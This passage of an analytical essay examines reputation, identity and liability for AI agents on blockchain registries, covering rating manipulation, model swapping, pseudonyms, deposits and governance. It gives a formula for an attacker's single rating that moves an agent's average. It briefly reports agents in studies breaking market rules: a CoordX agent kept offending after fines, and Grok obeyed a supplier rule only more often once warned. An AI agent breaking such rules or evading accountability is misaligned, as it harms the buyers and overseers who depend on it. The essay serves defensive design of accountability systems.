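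The scores aren't all on the same scale. On Base, reviewers also used the rating field to record agents' revenue in dollars, so an agent with ratings of 80 and 90 and a revenue entry of 1,600 has an average of 590.

Because the standard sets almost no limit on the number in a rating, one reviewer can move any average. If an agent has n ratings with an average of m, an attacker who wants an average of τ posts

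(n + 1)τ − nm.

A single rating of −855 reduces the average of an agent with nine previous ratings from 95 to 0. The most-rated agent in the study by Xiong and colleagues had 1,552 ratings averaging 99.9, and one rating of about −155,000 would have reduced its average to about 0. Capping ratings at 100 would prevent this, but the typical agent would still need only one more perfect rating to reach an average of 90. Using the median would limit the effect of outliers when an agent has many reviewers, but not when it has only one.

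To find fake reviewers, the researchers traced which account had first sent money to each reviewer's account. They flagged 73.5% of reviewers on Ethereum, 59.2% on BNB Smart Chain and 90.6% on Base for sharing a source of funds with others. This evidence is indirect, since two strangers can receive their first coins from the same place. But the largest groups also worked through long lists of agents, giving the same scores and labels, which looks automated. Removing the flagged ratings would leave 15.8% of rated agents on Ethereum, 77.9% on BNB Smart Chain and 86.8% on Base with no rating.

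Little money depends on these scores so far. The median agent on Base had received about 70 cents in payments that the researchers could trace to it, though a rating there costs only a quarter of a cent.

Xiong and colleagues recommend tying each rating to a real payment or task, limiting the influence of reviewers who share a source of funds, and making influence more expensive when more money is at stake. They haven't built or tested these changes. A payment receipt alone would be a weak safeguard, because an operator can buy from its own agent and get the money back.

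### A record without a lasting agent

Even an accurate record of an agent's past behavior may be little help in predicting what it will do next. *Dissociative Identity* (Hu, Rong and Van Kleek, 2026) argues that reputation can't work for language-model agents. Such an agent consists of a model, a prompt, a memory and some tools, and its operator can replace any of them overnight. ERC-8004 attaches the record to a blockchain identity, which stays the same even when these parts change.

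An operator can therefore earn good ratings with one model and then put a cheaper or less honest one behind the same name. It can also abandon a bad name and start the same agent under a new one. Someone else can copy a trusted agent's behaviour by sending it many questions, then alter the copy and profit from the resemblance. Under ERC-8004, a cheat can buy a good reputation without copying anything, because an agent's identity number keeps its ratings when the owner sells it.

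Hu and colleagues argue that a record can't serve its two purposes, predicting an agent's conduct and disciplining it. Past ratings don't predict the behaviour of a different model. Punishment doesn't teach the agent anything lasting, because the model's internal settings stay fixed while it is in use, and its operator can wipe any separate memory. Deleting the agent achieves little, because an identical one can start within seconds.

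The argument about prediction is strong, but part of it applies to more than agents. Restaurants keep their names when the chef leaves, and diners cope by relying more on recent reviews. *Reputation as Community Memory for the Agentic Web* describes a platform that likewise gives old ratings less weight. This helps against gradual change but not against a planned switch, because an agent can complete a thousand small, honest sales in a few hours and use the resulting record for one large fraud.

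The argument about discipline is weaker. An agent can take a penalty into account without having suffered one. In the supplier test by Okamoto and colleagues, Grok 4.1 Fast obeyed the rule far more often after reading that another company had been fined. The operator remembers past penalties, and it chooses the model and the prompt.

Hu and colleagues come close to conceding this when they discuss companies. A company has no body and its staff change, yet its reputation matters. They reply that shareholders can lose money and executives can go to prison. But an agent with a known operator also has people behind it who can lose money. So their objection is most convincing for agents whose operators nobody can find.

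They would rather constrain agents in advance and monitor them. They suggest, among other things, binding an agent's name to its exact configuration, so that any change to the model, prompt, tools or memory resets its reputation. It is hard to decide what should count as a change. An agent's memory may grow with every conversation, so a rule that counted every memory update would reset its reputation daily, while a rule that ignored memory would let an operator alter the agent's behaviour by changing its memory.

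A published hash of the model doesn't prove that the same model answers customers. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (Ramil, Al Kafi and colleagues, 2026) therefore proposes checking the agent's behaviour over time against its declared model. It also proposes a signed delegation that ties the agent to a responsible human.

### The price of a new name

Friedman and Resnick analysed the problem of fresh starts in *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (2001). If traders can freely change their names, one can cheat and then return as a stranger. Others can discourage this by treating every stranger badly until it has proved itself, which Friedman and Resnick call "paying dues".

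The merchants' game shows how high the dues must be. An honest trade brings 1, cheating an honest partner brings 2, and a payoff in the next round is worth 0.8 of one today. A cheat gains 1 now and has to pay the dues d in the next round, so honesty is at least as good if

0.8d ≥ 1, or d ≥ 1.25.

Every honest newcomer also loses 1.25. Someone who expects to trade for years can absorb this, but someone who wants to make a single trade worth 1 will stay away.

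Friedman and Resnick proved that this waste is hard to avoid. In a large population where traders meet at random, come and go, and occasionally make mistakes, no other arrangement produces significantly more cooperation than dues. An entry fee lets traders trust newcomers immediately, but it too keeps out those with little to gain.

A refundable deposit costs honest traders less than a non-refundable fee. If the largest possible fraud is worth $10,000, a fee of that size would drive nearly everyone away, while a deposit would cost an honest trader only the lost interest, or $300 a year at 3%. Small operators may still not have $10,000, and the deposit deters fraud only if the victim can prove the fraud before the trader withdraws the money. Hu and colleagues accept that large deposits could make fake identities unprofitable, but they regard this as economic regulation rather than reputation.

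A better scoring formula can't replace these costs. Hu and colleagues cite a 2005 proof by Cheng and Friedman that no useful reputation formula can both treat all names alike and resist one person posing as many. A scoring system therefore has to start from something else, such as a deposit, a verified identity or a reviewer the user already trusts.

### Naming the operator only after a proof

Friedman and Resnick also suggested giving each person one free pseudonym that they can't replace. Cryptography can keep the issuer from learning which pseudonym belongs to whom. Cheats then can't return under a new name, and honest newcomers don't have to accept worse treatment until they build a reputation. But somebody has to make sure each person gets only one pseudonym.

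A market of agents could go further and reveal the operator's name once there is proof of a violation:

1. An identity service checks who runs S and gives S a credential containing the operator's name in encrypted form.
2. S shows the credential to buyers. They can verify that a real operator stands behind S, but they can't read the name.
3. Several independent custodians each hold a part of the decryption key.
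4. A and B send the custodians the two receipts for item 7. Each custodian checks the signatures and the contradiction, and releases its part of the key if they are valid.
5. Once enough custodians have done so, the name becomes readable.

The group signatures that Kuykendall and colleagues proposed for accusers work in a similar way.

This arrangement suits violations that anyone can verify, because the custodians don't have to judge a dispute. It works much less well for a complaint about poor advice, since the custodians would be exposing someone based on an opinion. Enough dishonest custodians could also unmask an honest operator without proof. If a thief signed the second receipt with a stolen key, the custodians would expose the victim.

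Work on the first step has begun. Constantin (2026), in *Vint Cerf wants to give AI agents an identity*, reports that Cerf, one of the designers of the internet, has joined a project to show who is responsible for an agent. According to Domain Brief's *Ein halbes Dutzend Vorschläge will KI-Agenten ins Adressbuch des Internets schreiben*, the company behind the project, Identity Digital, wants the responsible party to remain traceable even after the agent changes its key or its web address gets a new owner. Under a rival proposal, Groundmark, identity services would confirm an operator's details and have to disclose how they checked them. The Internet Engineering Task Force held a special session on such ideas in July 2026 but had not set up a working group by September.

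Verified credentials would help with reviews as well, because a register could count operators instead of agents without publishing anyone's name.

### Containment without remorse

A sanction can be useful even if the offender learns nothing from it. *Deliberative Curation* (June 2026) treats sanctions as containment, meaning that suspending an agent protects others by removing its opportunities to offend, whether or not it regrets the offence or fears the next penalty. Suspension would have stopped the CoordX agent that kept offending in the town after being fined.

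Suspending an agent doesn't contain it if it can return under another name, so the suspension has to cover something the operator can't easily replace, such as its credential or its deposit. This may be harsh on an operator with a hundred agents if only one misbehaved. A market could suspend that agent at once and extend the suspension to the others only if they run the same faulty software or the operator fails to fix the problem.

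A market can also restrict newcomers before they do anything wrong, for example by limiting each new agent to sales of $10. These limits are another form of dues. They shouldn't rise just because an agent has completed many sales, since an operator can make a thousand sales in an afternoon by trading with itself. Tying the limit to the size of the deposit avoids this problem.

### From a proven act to a payment

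The receipts prove that S's key signed both sales. To get its money back, A still has to find out who controls the key, establish that this party is liable, and locate something it owns. A blockchain contract can skip these steps only if the operator has deposited money in advance. If B paid $5,000 for item 7 and S's deposit is $1,000, the contract can't collect the other $4,000.

A court can order payment from a bank account or the sale of property. It can also consider facts that a contract can't account for, such as whether the operator was careless or how much the buyer actually lost. But the operator may be in a country that won't enforce the judgment, or may be a company with no assets.

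Suppose B estimates an 80% chance of identifying the operator, a 70% chance of winning in court and a 50% chance of collecting. The expected recovery on the missing $4,000 is

0.8 × 0.7 × 0.5 × $4,000 = $1,120.

If a lawyer costs $3,000, B won't sue. Conditional disclosure could raise the first figure to nearly 100%, but the expected recovery would still be only $1,400. The typical agent on Base has only 70 cents of traceable payments, so no lawsuit could be worthwhile for it. Deposits suit small, frequent violations that a computer can check, while courts are better for rare, serious harm.

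Liability can also fall on the wrong person. Hu and colleagues warn that as agents delegate work to other agents, the human at the end of the chain may take the blame without having understood or controlled what happened. A market could hold each operator liable to its direct customer and let it recover the loss from the operator of the agent it hired. The customer then wouldn't have to trace the whole chain, but the first operator would bear the loss if the next one couldn't pay.

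### Agents without an owner

Some agents may have no operator to sue. Hu and colleagues list agents launched by other agents, agents deployed by online collectives, and abandoned agents that keep running. They also describe agents that control their own digital wallets and may earn enough to pay for their computing. They expect such cases to become more common, and conclude that holding operators accountable will work less often.

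An agent with no known owner may still have one. Somebody launched it, somebody may be taking its profits, and some company is probably renting it a computer. Lawmakers could make whoever deploys an agent responsible for it until another identified party takes over. This would discourage people from abandoning agents to escape liability, but it wouldn't help a victim if the deployer had died or gone bankrupt.

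Hu and colleagues discuss a proposal by Arbel and colleagues for a new kind of company that humans own and AI systems run. The company could own property, sign contracts, and sue or be sued in its own name. A victim would have a defendant with assets, even if no human had made the decision that caused the harm. Hu and colleagues consider this a useful addition, but point out that it restructures liability without holding the agent itself accountable through its reputation.

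Traders can refuse to deal with an ownerless agent unless it has put up a deposit, even if no one has settled who is legally responsible for it. Taking the deposit compensates the victim whether or not the agent responds to losing money. It deters violations only if the software itself responds to the loss, since there is no owner to deter.

### Who writes the rules and checks the enforcers

Three people wrote the first draft of ERC-8004, and anyone could comment on it. One commenter objected that the standard was basically a register of service addresses and could not provide as much trust as claimed. Developers choose their own labels under the standard, so nobody decides what a good rating means.

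The register provides no way to appeal a rating. A rated agent can attach a reply to an unfair rating, but only the reviewer can withdraw the rating. *A dataset of early blockchain-registered AI agents on Ethereum* (2026) contains no withdrawals.

Whoever turns ratings into decisions holds the real power. Each reader can choose which reviewers to count, but many will leave that choice to a scoring service. Xiong and colleagues report that one such service, Helixa, already ignores the register's average and calculates its own score for agents on Base. If most buyers relied on one service, it could shut S out of the market without changing any entry in the register, much as browser makers can shut out a certificate authority.

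A 2026 proposal for agent economies applies the constitutional principle of separation of powers, which assigns rule-making, enforcement and judgment to different bodies. In the market for machine parts, the traders might vote on the rule that a sale is final, and a contract might hold the deposits and take them when somebody submits two valid receipts. A separate panel would hear S's defence that a thief had stolen its key. The panel would publish its reasons, and it would receive no share of the fines, so it would gain nothing by convicting.

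Experiments support some of these parts. CoordX World tested independent checks on a dishonest host, and Ethereum's automatic fines have worked for years, although only for contradictions that need no interpretation. Ye and Steinhardt compared several ways of judging reports, but they wrote the rules themselves. None of this work tested whether rival operators could agree on rules or whether an appeals panel would correct more mistakes than it made.

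Voting on the rules may be the hardest part. If every registered agent has a vote, an operator can buy a majority by paying to register enough agents. If votes are weighted by deposit, the richest operators write the rules. Giving each operator one vote avoids both problems, but then whoever verifies operators' identities decides who may vote.
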